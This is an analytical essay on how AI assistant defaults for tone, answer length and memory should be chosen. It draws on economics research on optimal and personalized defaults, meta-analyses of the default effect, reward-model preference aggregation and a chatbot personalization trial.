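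where $\eta$ is that person's opt-out cost relative to the average. At $\beta = 1/3$ the value is zero. Below that, people stay with settings so far from their ideal that they lose more than they save, and the designer should choose a default that drives them away. On a menu with only a few options, such as ChatGPT's tone presets, $\beta$ drops out of the formula. When opting out is cheap, nearly everyone who stays with an option on a short menu wants exactly that option, so it is right to minimize opt-outs even if people exaggerate the hassle badly.

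A plain count of opt-outs works if what people want is unrelated to how hard they find switching. With an assistant, the two could easily be related. If people who are comfortable with settings menus tend to like terse answers, and people who avoid menus tend to like full explanations, the count mostly reflects what the first group wants. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell simulated a strong correlation of this kind. The plain count never achieved 95% of the possible gain, while a count weighted by $\omega$ achieved more than 99% as long as over 51% of people opted out.

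The rule of minimizing opt-outs is also less reliable when preferences have two peaks. If many users want about 50 words and many want about 450, a default of 250 may be close enough to both that few people bother to change it. In the simulations, when 60% of people stayed with the default, the rule favored the trough between the peaks, though people would have been better off with a default near the higher peak. In the worst of these cases, the rule achieved only 75% to 80% of the possible gain.

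Opt-out counts are an even worse guide when comparing a common default with an inferred one. If 60% of mismatched users leave the common default and 10% leave the inferred one, 18 people opt out of the first and 2 opt out of the second, although the costs are almost equal. If inference accuracy fell to 75%, the cost of the inferred default would rise to 235, against 192 for the common default. Still only two or three people would opt out of the inferred default, so a company that took the low count as proof of success would pick the worse design.

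Bernheim and Mueller Gastell recommend getting better data by requiring a trial group to make an active choice and seeing what its members pick. They also point out that their theory, like those of earlier economists, leaves out the effort of working out what one wants. It counts only the effort of making the change, such as filling in a form. Peter has to read a few answers before he knows what length he likes, so working out his preference may take him more effort than changing the setting.

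### Procrastination and active choice

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) models people who mean to change a setting but keep putting it off. The hassle of changing it varies randomly from one period to the next, and is greater on busy days. Each period, a person can switch to their ideal setting or wait and bear a loss that grows with the square of the distance between the default and that ideal. Waiting can be sensible because tomorrow may be less busy, but people who give today's hassle too much weight wait too long.

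In this model, a mild mismatch can do more harm in total than a severe one because the user may never correct it. Suppose an assistant's answers are slightly too long for Ruth. Skimming each one takes her only a few extra seconds, so she never bothers to change the setting and keeps skimming for years. If every answer were four pages long, she would change it within the hour.

Carroll and colleagues show that when people procrastinate, the best policy is always one of three. A default in the center of the range is best when people want similar things and procrastinate little. Active choice is best when they procrastinate a lot, even if their wishes differ only slightly. A default nearer one end of the range can be best when wishes vary widely and procrastination is mild. It prompts people at the far end to opt out at once and lets those near the default wait until they are less busy. Carroll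 and colleagues note that this third policy conflicts with minimizing opt-outs, because the designer deliberately provokes some of them.

In the 100-user case, a low value of $a$ represents procrastination. If more than five in six mismatched users switched promptly, the total loss from a common brief default would be less than 150, and asking everyone would no longer be worthwhile.

The model also covers individual defaults based on imperfect information. Carroll and colleagues explain that only the differences among people who receive the same prediction then matter. The designer still has to decide whether to set a default or ask for each such group.

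For the 100 users, the assistant could infer some people's settings and ask the others. If it is right for 80% of each group, it predicts "brief" for 62 people and is wrong about 6 of them. It predicts "detailed" for 38 people and is wrong about 14. Giving brief answers to the 62 produces a loss of about 56. Asking the other 38 adds 57, while giving them all detailed answers would add about 132. The total loss is about 113, lower than asking everyone (150) or inferring for everyone (188). With these numbers, asking is better whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above about 16%, provided the system knows how unsure it is. ChatGPT's offer to save a tone preference resembles this design. Carroll and colleagues expected mixtures of defaults and active choice to be the most useful.

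They argue for active choice only on matters that people understand better than the designer does. They would have employees choose how much to save but keep a default for how to invest the savings, since professionals tend to choose investments better than households do. By the same reasoning, an assistant could sensibly ask Ruth how long she likes her answers. It is less clear that a new user can judge what a memory feature will retain and how the company may use it.

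### When people leave a setting alone

In the basic case, nine out of ten mismatched users leave the setting alone. This is a mistake under the formula, because each would gain 6 by switching. But perhaps using the settings menu is more of a burden for them than the formula allows for, and they are right not to switch.

Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, study how a designer should choose a default without knowing why people stick with it. Their "as-if" cost is the cost of opting out that would explain people's choices, and $\pi$ is the share of that cost that makes people worse off. This share is 1 for someone who rationally avoids the effort of opting out and 0 for someone who never noticed there was a choice. A designer can estimate the as-if cost from people's choices but can't infer $\pi$ from them.

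Goldin and Reck prove that forcing an active choice is the best policy if $\pi$ is low enough for everyone, and the worst if it is high enough. In the 100-user case, active choice has the lowest total loss of the designs in the table if choosing a length imposes a loss of 1.5 on each new user. If the loss is really 4, because the user has to read samples and compare them, the total is 400, far more than if everyone were left with brief answers.

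In Goldin and Reck's pension data, the median employee behaved as though opting out cost about $2,000. If the real cost was less than 8% of that, or about $160, the employer should have made everyone choose. Otherwise, the best default was the contribution rate that minimized opt-outs. The right policy therefore depends on how much of the apparent cost is real, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle this. The case for active choice is also weaker if people choose badly.

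The same ambiguity affects inferred defaults, because a system that learns from behavior has to interpret inaction. Suppose Ruth gets long answers for six months and never complains. The system may infer that she likes them, when in fact she never found the setting to change them, and give her an individual default that only copies the old common one.

### Better defaults and less attention

When people expect a default to be good, they may accept it hastily, with little regard for whether it suits them. *Defaults and Attention* (Caplin and Martin, 2017) calls this the "drop out" effect. In the paper's experiment, which measured attention by response time, the effect could completely offset the benefit of a high-quality default.

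Paying less attention can also be rational, and Caplin and Martin find moderate evidence that people drop out under the conditions their model predicts. In the 100-user case, fixing a wrong setting means a loss of 4 instead of 10. Suppose that checking a setting adds a loss of 1.5. If the default is right for 70% of people, a check saves 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 on average, so checking is worthwhile. If it is right for 80%, a check saves only 1.2, so checking is not worthwhile. Rational users therefore stop checking when the default improves from 70% to 80%, and they are still better off because their average loss falls from 2.7 to 2.

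Users lose out if they trust the default too much. Suppose it is right for 72% of them, but they believe it is right for nearly everyone and never check it. Their average loss is then 2.8, slightly more than with a default that is right for 70% but that they would have checked. A company that advertises settings "tailored to you" encourages this mistake if the tailoring is only a little better than a common default.

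The attention people save on one setting may be useful elsewhere, though. *The Double Dividend of Attention-Releasing Policies* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants had two tasks, and a high-quality default in one also improved their decisions in the other. If Ruth doesn't have to think about answer length, she may have more patience for deciding whether the assistant should read her email. Both experiments concern defaults in general rather than inferred ones. Their results are compatible because what people lose by not checking a setting depends on how good it is, and what they gain depends on what else needs their attention.

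### Sunstein's comparison of three designs

Sunstein's *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* (2012) compares common defaults, active choice and personalized defaults by their decision costs (the time and effort of choosing) and error costs (the harm from ending up with the wrong option). In the formula, $k$ is a decision cost and $L$ is an error cost.

Sunstein prefers a common default to active choice when the matter is confusing and unfamiliar, when people would rather not choose, and when they don't differ in relevant ways. He prefers active choice when people do differ, know the subject and want to decide, and when the designer is ill-informed or untrustworthy. Accurate personalized defaults seem to him better than either, because they account for differences between people without requiring anyone to do anything. He compares them to spouses and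 close friends ordering for each other in a restaurant, though he concedes in a footnote that people often misjudge what their family and friends like.

In the 2012 draft, Sunstein claimed that personalized defaults offer "almost all of the advantages of active choosing without the disadvantages", at least when people can trust the designer. In the published version, *Deciding by Default* (2013), he changed this to "most (not all)" of the advantages. The trust condition is hard to meet for an AI assistant, whose maker may earn more from a user who leaves memory on. Competition helps only if users can see the setting well enough to switch assistants over it.

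Sunstein is more cautious about privacy. People differ greatly in how much they care about it, and he suggests asking them when there is doubt, so that nobody gives up privacy without explicitly agreeing. For an assistant, this suggests asking users to make an active choice about memory, and possibly inferring their preferred tone once they have turned it on.

### Learning defaults from people who had time to choose

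Porat and Strahilevitz (2014), in *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data*, extend Sunstein's idea by asking how the law could put it into practice. Their leading example is inheritance without a will. In the studies they cite, 55% of married fathers left everything to their spouse, compared with 34% of married mothers. They ask why the law should give both groups the same default, when anyone who disagrees with the default could still write a will.

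The formula suggests a smaller gain than one might expect from the gap between 55% and 34%. Consider only whether the spouse gets everything, and take 100 fathers and 100 mothers. A common default of "not everything" mismatches 55 fathers and 34 mothers, or 89 people. Separate defaults for men and women mismatch 45 fathers and 34 mothers, or 79 people. The law would treat people differently by sex to get ten more cases right out of 200. Porat and Strahilevitz call such crude defaults imprecise and potentially morally problematic, and prefer finer ones that combine many characteristics.

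To build these finer defaults, they would give a small part of the population, whom they call "guinea pigs", plenty of information and time to choose. Everyone else would get the default chosen by the guinea pigs who most resemble them in personality, demographics and past behavior. An assistant company could similarly pay a few thousand users to try several answer lengths for a week each and then choose which to keep.

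This would remove one ambiguity that Goldin and Reck identify, because the data would come from people who had compared the options. But the company would still need data about each new user to match them to a guinea pig, and two people who behave alike may want different things. Porat and Strahilevitz concede that some objections to personalized defaults have significant force. The objections they list include privacy, stereotyping, abuse by merchants, and consumers changing their behavior to get a better default.

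### Lost learning, wrong predictions and old preferences

Someone who has to choose learns what the options are. Sunstein grants that personalized defaults don't teach people anything and that active choice is better in this respect. If the assistant guesses correctly that Peter likes detail, he may never find out that he can ask for a summary first and the reasoning afterwards. In the 100-user case, the mixture of inferring and asking is better than asking everybody by about 37. Asking everybody would be just as good if learning were worth only about 0.6 to each of the 62 users whom the mixture doesn't ask. That seems plausible for a product people use every day, but less so for one they use once a year.

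Average accuracy can also hide differences between groups. The basic case assumes that the system is right for 80% of each group. But a system could also get 80 of 100 settings right by being correct for 69 of the 70 users like Ruth and only 11 of the 30 like Peter. The total harm from errors would be the same, but most of the minority would still have the majority's setting, and the company would be telling them it was personal. Tests of how accurately models infer preferences are therefore more useful if they report results for each group.

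Preferences also change. Suppose that 17 of the 100 users change their minds, in roughly equal numbers each way, and that the system never updates its predictions. The individual defaults then mismatch about 30 users instead of 20 and lose their advantage over the common default. The common default does no worse than before, because about 30 users still want detail.

Updating the profile helps, but an inferred default can prevent the assistant from getting the evidence that would correct it. If Ruth has had only two-sentence answers since last spring, she has had no chance to show that she would now read a longer one. Sunstein imagines personalized defaults that change daily or even hourly, which would need a steady supply of new choices. An assistant could get them by occasionally offering a longer answer and seeing whether she takes it, though this would sometimes annoy her. If the default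 changes very often, a user also can't learn to work around it.

### Pooled ratings as a common default

An assistant's built-in style, itself a common default, comes partly from ratings: raters see two answers to the same request and say which is better. The developer fits a second model, called a reward model, that gives every answer a score, and then trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends on the difference between their scores:

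$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose a reward model gives each answer a single score. If 70 of 100 raters always prefer the brief answer and 30 always prefer the detailed one, the brief answer's score will be about 0.85 higher. The difference would be the same if all 100 raters were nearly indifferent and each picked the brief answer 70% of the time. The scores therefore can't be used to tell whether raters have opposite tastes or share a slight preference, and training on them pushes the assistant toward brief answers for everyone.

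In the 2023 paper *Distributional Preference Learning*, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied such training when raters differ in ways that the data don't record. They proved that, if raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, the reward model ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is the average share of raters who prefer an answer to each alternative. The ranking depends on how many raters prefer an answer, but not on how much it matters to them.

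Choosing a common default by counting ratings can produce the wrong one even by the standard of total loss. Suppose that a detailed answer causes a loss of 10 for each of the 70 users like Ruth, but a brief one causes a loss of 30 for each of the 30 like Peter, because they miss things they needed to know. If nobody switches, the total loss is 900 under a brief default and 700 under a detailed one, yet 70 of the 100 users rate brief answers higher. Sunstein makes the same point about majority rule: if 55% of people slightly prefer one default and 45% strongly prefer another, the designer should probably choose the second.

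Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and rate information about grants for low-income students as less useful than other content. The company trains the chatbot on those ratings, so it mentions the grants less often. Most users gain slightly, while the students who need the grants to afford college lose a great deal. These students can't easily fix this by changing a setting, because they may not know the grants exist.

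The three researchers propose that the reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that raters may disagree because of something missing from the data, such as their income or how much they already know. The developer can then avoid answers that some raters strongly dislike, or have the assistant ask the user what they need.

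## Experiments on how strongly defaults hold

The 100-user case assumed that one in ten people with the wrong setting would change it. In experiments, the share of people who switch away from a default ranges from almost none to more than half, sometimes within a single company. The default effect is people's tendency to keep or choose an option more often because it is preselected.

### Retirement saving and organ donation

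*The Limits of Defaults* (White, Jiang and Albarracín, 2021) summarizes the two studies that made the default effect famous. In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea reported that 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when enrollment was the default, compared with 50% when they had to sign up. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be organ donors. People given a default could change it with one click. When the default was not to donate, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% when the default was to donate and 79% when there was no default and they had to choose.

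Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries and found a wider gap. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* (Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues, 2025) gives donor registration rates of 99.5% in Austria, where people are donors unless they opt out, and 36% in Germany, where they have to opt in. The Austrian figure measures how few people formally opt out, and a company that turns memory on for everyone could report a similar figure without knowing how many users want memory on.

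The effect on actual donations is much smaller. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out default raised the rate of deceased donors by about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people. Güntürkün and colleagues compared six countries that switched to opt-out between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. Deceased donors rose by 7%, which could easily be chance. Living donors, whom the policy did not target, fell by 29%, apparently because people believed that the new default had solved the shortage. Three of the six countries switched in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting hospitals, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

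One reason for the gap is that relatives usually have a say. All six countries at first let families override the presumed consent. According to *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation*, 60% of the Dutch families approached by doctors agreed in 2021 and 56% in 2025, compared with a peak of 48% under the old system. *Qualitative Content and Discourse Analysis Comparing the Current Consent Systems* noted in 2024 that consent rates in England had not risen since the 2020 switch. Among potential English donors whose registration status was known, 37% had opted in by 2025 and about 3% had opted out. The other 60% had done neither, so their relatives had only a default to guide them.

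### From 0.68 to nearly zero

In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 default studies with 73,675 participants. They found an average effect of 0.68 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.83), measured as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. In Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, members of the team explained that this means people choosing between two options pick the preselected one 27% more often on average.

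The average combines very different results. Several studies found no significant effect, and two found a negative one. White and colleagues point out that the effects ranged from about −0.5 to 2, and that the study characteristics recorded in the meta-analysis together explained only 6.7% of the variation. In one reversal they list, 75% of parents accepted a vaccine for their sons when the default was no vaccination, but only 52% did when the default was to vaccinate.

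A later meta-analysis by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects of nudges, which are changes in how options are presented, such as setting a default. The average $d$ was 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, assuming that studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. The average fell to 0.04, or to 0.11 when they used only the most precise estimate from each study.

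Defaults belong to the group of nudges that change the structure of a decision, and this group held up best after the correction. Its average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 with the most precise estimates. The data fit no average effect and some average effect about equally well in the first calculation, but favor some effect by about three to one in the second. Maier and colleagues did not analyze defaults separately, so their paper does not show that defaults do nothing. But the 0.68 also comes mostly from published studies, and it is probably too high.

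The research blog Data Colada objected that an average over such different interventions has little meaning. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agreed that the variation was important, and their original paper had already noted that some nudges might work even if the average was zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) adds that the correction assumes true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. Since 91% of the observed effects are positive, a curve centered near zero would require many unpublished negative results. The data are equally consistent with most nudges doing very little, a few doing a lot, and hardly any backfiring. Using a method that doesn't assume a bell curve, the blog estimates that about 72% of the significant positive results would recur if the studies were repeated exactly.

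The blog also traced the largest effect in the data, a $d$ of 3.08, to a cafeteria study in which people who got bigger portions ate more. A bigger portion is not much like a preselected setting. The $d$ was also inflated because everyone who finished the dish had the same score, which shrank the standard deviation. Measured by calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8.

These averages cannot be used to predict what will happen to a particular setting in an assistant, but they show that a default does not always hold simply because it is the default.

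### Defaults over months and years

Most experiments measure a choice once, soon after people encounter the default. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied the longer-term effects at nine US companies that introduced automatic retirement saving. Some companies enrolled new employees automatically, some raised each person's saving rate every year unless the person opted out, and some did both. The researchers compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

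The long-run increase in saving was 0.6% of income, compared with the 2.6% estimated by extrapolating from the first year, an approach early research encouraged. Part of the shortfall is specific to pensions, because employees changed jobs before they had earned the employer's full contribution and took out 42% of their balances when they left. The other causes could also apply to software. People without the automatic default gradually raised their own saving, which narrowed the gap, and many people rejected the annual increase. Earlier work had suggested that about 85% would accept it, but across 21 companies only 43% did so on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third.

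Acceptance was higher, at 60% or more, in a larger set of plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Choi and colleagues suggest that the dates may have been more noticeable to the employees in their sample. If so, people would probably abandon a default for tone sooner than a default for memory. Ruth gets an answer that is too long every time she asks something, but she may go months without any sign that the assistant has remembered her.

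Defaults can also hold more strongly when people have little time to think. White and colleagues gave 122 people a ten-cent bonus and asked whether they would donate it to a children's cancer charity, with either giving or keeping as the default. In later experiments they limited the time for such decisions, in some cases to two seconds. A default to donate raised donations mainly when people decided quickly, and had little or no effect when they had more time. Haste can't fully explain why defaults hold, because new employees have weeks to decide about a pension and Madrian and Shea still found a large effect. But the experiments suggest that more users will keep the default memory setting if they see it on a sign-up screen, which people hurry through to reach the chat, than if they have gone to the settings to think about it.

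### Effort, recommendation and reference point

Researchers usually give three reasons why people keep defaults. Keeping a default takes less effort than replacing it. People may also take it as a recommendation from whoever set it. Finally, it can serve as a reference point, because once people regard an option as theirs, switching feels like giving something up.

Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects in studies whose defaults looked like a recommendation or the status quo, but found no such pattern for the effort of changing the default. The studies also differ in many other ways, so an experiment that varies these causes within one group of people is better evidence.

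*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports an experiment with 949 employees of Afghanistan's largest mobile phone company. The researchers randomly assigned each employee a default contribution of 0% or 5% of salary to a new savings account and, separately, an employer match of 0%, 25% or 50%. Two months later, employees with the 5% default were 40 percentage points more likely to be saving than those with the 0% default. A 50% match had about the same effect.

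The employees knew that a lottery had set their default, so they had no reason to take it as advice. Of the 472 people who started at 0%, only 6 moved to 5%, the other rate in the lottery. Most of those who began saving chose the maximum of 10%. Changing the rate took only a call, email or text message to the personnel department, and in surveys most employees knew their rate and how to change it.

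After the first weeks, when employees had almost stopped switching, the researchers tried to get them to reconsider. The table shows how many employees changed their saving rate on the day of each event or the day after.

| Event | Employees | Share who changed their rate |
|---|---|---|
| First payday | 943 | 2.3% |
| Later paydays | 936 | 0.2% |
| Phone survey about their finances | 441 | 0.7% |
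| Text reminder with the number to call | 224 | 2.7% |
| Financial consultation | 469 | 11.5% |

Reminders had little effect, so forgetfulness was not the main cause. The consultation worked better, especially the part that calculated how much a person would save at different rates. People who gave too much weight to the present in separate tests were more likely to stay with their default. Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that employees found it hard to work out which rate they wanted and kept putting off the decision.

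That conclusion fits the evidence, with two reservations. The consultation included an opportunity to switch, so some people may have changed their rate because they could do it on the spot. Also, nearly nine in ten people who had the consultation still didn't switch. Some were probably content, since satisfaction with the default was a common reason employees gave for staying.

The experiment did not test the reference point. LSE's *How app defaults nudge everyday choices* (2025) describes research that comes closer to doing so. Nicolette Sullivan and her colleagues tracked people's eye movements as they chose between two snacks or two gift cards. People took longer when one option was preselected, which is hard to explain if a default is mainly a way to save effort. They seemed to give the preselected option extra value and then compare the two. That extra value was often too small to matter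 to someone with a firm goal, such as a person craving something sweet who was offered a healthy snack.

### The three mechanisms in a settings menu

The effort of deciding is probably the strongest of these reasons for keeping an assistant's default settings. Switching a tone preset takes a few taps, but Peter still has to work out which one he wants. The Afghan consultation suggests that an assistant could make this easier by answering one of Peter's own questions in two styles and letting him pick, much as the savings calculation helped with pensions. Memory is harder to preview because its benefits and embarrassments come later.

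Inattention should matter much more for AI assistants than it did in the Afghanistan experiment, where the phone company trained every employee on the account and sent them a text message each payday. Few people get any training in ChatGPT's settings.

Defaults probably also hold partly because users treat them as recommendations. An assistant's defaults aren't set at random, so users can reasonably suppose that the company chose settings that work. An inferred default could hold more strongly if the assistant presents it as chosen for that particular user. But White and colleagues cite a study of keyboards, computers and vacation packages in which skeptical consumers moved away from the default. A user who thinks that memory is on because it helps the company sell advertising might do the same.

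The reference point should have little effect on the first day and more as time passes. A new user has no memories to lose, but turning memory off after a year means giving up the profile built in that time. In a related result from the Afghan study, Blumenstock and colleagues removed the company's contributions after six months and made everybody decide whether to continue. Of those who had started at 0%, 40% chose to save, compared with 50% of those who had started at 5%. The second group had also come to see saving as more important and more affordable. Living with a default had changed what some people wanted, so even if a survey found that long-standing users were happy with memory, it would not show that they would have chosen it at the start.

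Jachimowicz's team also expects defaults to be strongest where people's preferences are weak, and gives the search engine as an example. More than three quarters of searches went through Google, partly because it was the default in several browsers, and Google paid Apple and Mozilla billions of dollars in a year for that position. The payments show how much Google, which had excellent data, thought the default was worth, but not how many users would otherwise have gone elsewhere, since many would have chosen Google anyway.

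### How many people change a software setting

The Afghan data show that there is no general share of users who change a default, because the share depends on how attractive the alternative is. All the employees worked for one company and could change their rate in the same easy way. By the end of February, about five weeks after the first payday, 1 of the 161 employees who started at 0% with no company contribution had changed their rate (under 1%), compared with 89 of the 159 who started at 0% with a 50% company contribution (56%). Advice on software design often includes a round figure for the share of users who ever change a setting, but such a figure is worthless without a published sample, a period and a description of the setting.

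The best measurement from working software comes from a car maker's website. In *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults* (2020), Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues observed customers for 49 weeks as they configured cars worth about €58,000 on average. Customers made 1,123 configurations on versions of the site with preselected options, such as a certain steering wheel or upholstery, and 7,485 on the standard version, which had none. In the researchers' statistical model, preselecting an option multiplied the odds of a customer choosing it by about 2.8, which would raise the share of customers choosing an option from 30% to about 54%.

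That is a large effect for a purchase that people take seriously, though customers chose whether to try the experimental site, so those who saw defaults may have differed from those who didn't. Customers also had to go through these choices to place an order, whereas users don't have to open an assistant's tone menu, so more of them may keep its defaults. For memory and other privacy settings, a usable figure would need to include how many users started with each value and how many had changed it after a given time.

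### What an accepted default reveals

A system that infers preferences from behavior will see far more accepted defaults than rejected ones. In the 100-user case with a common default of brief answers, all 70 people who want brief answers keep the default, but so do 27 of the 30 who want detail. Seeing a user keep the default therefore raises the estimated chance that they want brief answers only from 70% to 72%. Seeing a user switch is far more informative, because all three people who switch want detail.

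The same arithmetic applies when a system checks its own guesses. In the earlier example, it was right about 56 of the 62 people for whom it predicted "brief", or 90%. If one in ten of the people it guessed wrong switches, its accuracy among those who keep the setting is 91%. A company that counted every uncorrected guess as a success would report an accuracy of about 99%.

Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment shows how misleading it can be to treat acceptance of a default as a preference. When the default was not to be an organ donor, 58% remained non-donors. In the group that had to answer without a default, only 21% declined. Because the groups were otherwise alike, at least 37 of every 58 non-donors would probably have said yes if asked. A system that recorded "does not want to donate" for all of them would have been wrong about nearly two thirds. The gap is wide, although the experiment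 had only 161 participants and the question was hypothetical.

Accepting a default also influences people's next choice less than choosing the same option without one. Donkers and colleagues asked 1,589 people to plan a trip to Toronto by picking a hotel and then a rental car. The four-star hotel cost only $5 more than the three-star one, and over 90% took it whether or not it was preselected. Among those who chose it with no default, 48% went on to choose the luxury car. The figure was 36% among those who accepted it as a default labeled "Recommended for you!", close to the 32% among people who chose the car first. People seem to have come to think of themselves as wanting quality only when they chose the hotel without a default. A system that inferred a taste for luxury from the hotel booking alone would have been wrong about those who accepted the recommendation.

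In the car study, customers who actively chose an expensive option became a little more willing to pay for the next one, while those who accepted an expensive default became slightly less willing, perhaps because they were watching the running total. An assistant would therefore be making a mistake if it took Ruth's acceptance of a friendly tone as a reason to add emojis.

Rejecting a default is better evidence of what a user wants for that setting, but it is less clear how much it shows about other settings. In an experiment on buying a sofa, 54% of those who turned down an expensive default frame also picked the cheaper fabric, compared with 46% of those who chose the cheap frame without a default. The few people who rejected the default hotel chose cars much like those of people who had picked the cheap hotel without a default. Among the car buyers, rejecting a default had no detectable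 effect on the next choice. So if Peter switches from brief answers to detailed ones, the assistant should treat this as fairly strong evidence that he wants longer answers, but as weaker evidence that he also wants a formal tone.

To use these findings, a system has to store how each setting came about. "Prefers brief answers" could mean that Ruth asked for them, that she turned down long ones, or that she has never touched the setting. Only the first two are good reasons to carry the preference over to a new task.

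## Trials that compare individual settings with common ones

Most experiments on defaults give each group of people a different starting value. *Tailored to you*, a trial that Google DeepMind researchers published in September 2026, comes closer to the choice an AI company faces. Some participants talked to a chatbot that had information about them, and others to one that had none. The two groups rated their chatbots almost identically.

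### Five days of advice from a chatbot

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Everyone first filled in a questionnaire about their life, personality, values and habits, which took a median of 26 minutes. On each of the next five study days, they spent 15 to 20 minutes talking with a chatbot about relationships. Each day had its own topic, such as personal boundaries or planning a difficult conversation. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 992 finished all five and passed at least one attention check.

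Each participant got one of three chatbots at random. The control chatbot started afresh every day. The memory chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, and the survey chatbot a summary of the questionnaire. Participants didn't know which version they had, and the model was instructed not to mention its summary.

The table gives effect sizes as differences from the control group in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level. For daily ratings, the standard deviation leaves out stable differences between people, so these effects look larger than they would in the usual calculation.

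| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| How personalized the chatbot seemed | 0.67* | 0.79* |
| Closeness to the chatbot, five-day average | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Competence, first day | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Appropriateness, first day | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Usefulness, extra growth per day | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Friendliness, kindness and pleasantness | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| Creepiness | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Regret about sharing information | 0.08 | 0.13 |
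| Confidence in one's own abilities | −0.09 | 0.00 |
| Intimacy of the conversation, first day | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Self-reported disclosure over the five days | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Disclosures counted in the messages | 0.25 | not significant |
| Willingness to act on the advice, first day | −0.35* | −0.41* |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | 0.17* | 0.10 |
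| Comfort asking a chatbot for advice | −0.08 | −0.07 |
| Comfort asking a friend, relative to a chatbot | not significant | 0.25 |
| Comfort asking an expert, relative to a chatbot | not significant | 0.29* |
| Acceptable to seek advice from AI | −0.23* | −0.16* |
| Acceptable to seek emotional support from AI | −0.16* | −0.03 |
| Acceptable to have friendships with AI | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Acceptable to share intimate information with AI | −0.09 | −0.11 |

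Participants clearly noticed the personalization, but it made little difference to what they thought of the chatbot. Closeness ratings rose in all three groups by about 0.15 points per session on a seven-point scale, or 0.6 points from the first day to the last, while the survey and control groups differed by only 0.06 points on average. Ratings of competence and usefulness also rose in every group.

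### Where the groups differed

The groups differed most in whether people said they would act on the day's advice. On the first day, agreement on a seven-point scale was 0.34 points lower in the memory group than in the control group, and 0.39 points lower in the survey group. By the fifth day, the survey group's gap had shrunk by about half.

The researchers suggest that a chatbot may seem presumptuous if it has information about someone it has just met. This can't explain the memory group's first day, because its chatbot had no memories yet. However, both personalized chatbots already had long instructions on how to personalize, and the researchers concede in a footnote that these may explain the difference. In the published prompts, those instructions also include matching the user's tone, while the control chatbot's do not. Part of the effect may therefore have come from how the model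 wrote rather than from information about the user.

People also told the memory chatbot more about themselves. A language model counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts that participants disclosed, averaging 3.34 in the memory group and 3.04 in the control group. That difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052), but the count rose significantly faster in the memory group over the five days. The memory group didn't describe its conversations as more intimate, so people may have been sharing more without noticing. If this happens in ordinary use, turning memory on increases the amount of personal data available to store.

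To measure over-reliance, the researchers asked people to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip and offered them AI suggestions, half of which were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. Neither form of personalization made people accept more of the impossible suggestions. The memory group did accept slightly more of the plausible ones, but that does little harm.

After five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before. The survey group showed no such decline in comfort with asking friends and experts. The researchers speculate that a chatbot that draws on a questionnaire seems more like a machine than one that remembers earlier conversations, and so is less of a substitute for a person.

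Some of these differences may be due to chance. The researchers had planned to test closeness, over-reliance, disclosure, comfort and regret, and they corrected those results for the number of comparisons. Only the survey group's greater comfort with experts remained significant. Their tests of the other outcomes were exploratory and uncorrected. One caption in the paper suggests that the survey increased regret and that memory made the chatbot less creepy, but neither difference is significant.

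### What the trial can show about memory defaults

The trial weakens the claim that people are less satisfied with an assistant that has no memory. If memory doesn't make an assistant more useful, users lose little when the common default is "off". But the trial involved relationship advice on a new topic each day, so the chatbot had little reason to use the previous day's conversation. Memory would save time every day for someone working on the same mortgage application all week, because they wouldn't have to explain it again.

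The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of at least 0.30, so it could easily have missed smaller ones. In the survey group, the data are compatible with anything from almost no change in regret to an increase of about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale.

The trial is also weak evidence about inferred defaults for tone or length. The model was instructed to use what people had stated and not to speculate further about them, and nobody measured whether it gave each person the answer length they preferred. Unlike users of Claude's memory files, participants couldn't view or correct the summary. Most outcomes were opinions about the chatbot, and a few were behavior. The closest measure of welfare was people's confidence in their own abilities, which didn't change.

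### Other experiments with chatbots

*Tailored to you* summarizes a 2025 trial by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues that also varied whether a chatbot had access to earlier conversations. Access made no difference to how engaging or likable people found the chatbot, or to their social and emotional health. But it made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend and to think AI is conscious.

In a 2026 study, Kirk and another group of colleagues found that people preferred answers from models trained further on users' preferences over both unpersonalized answers and answers from a model that had only read a description of the user. Today's products mostly rely on such descriptions, so the weak results for memory may partly reflect how companies build it.

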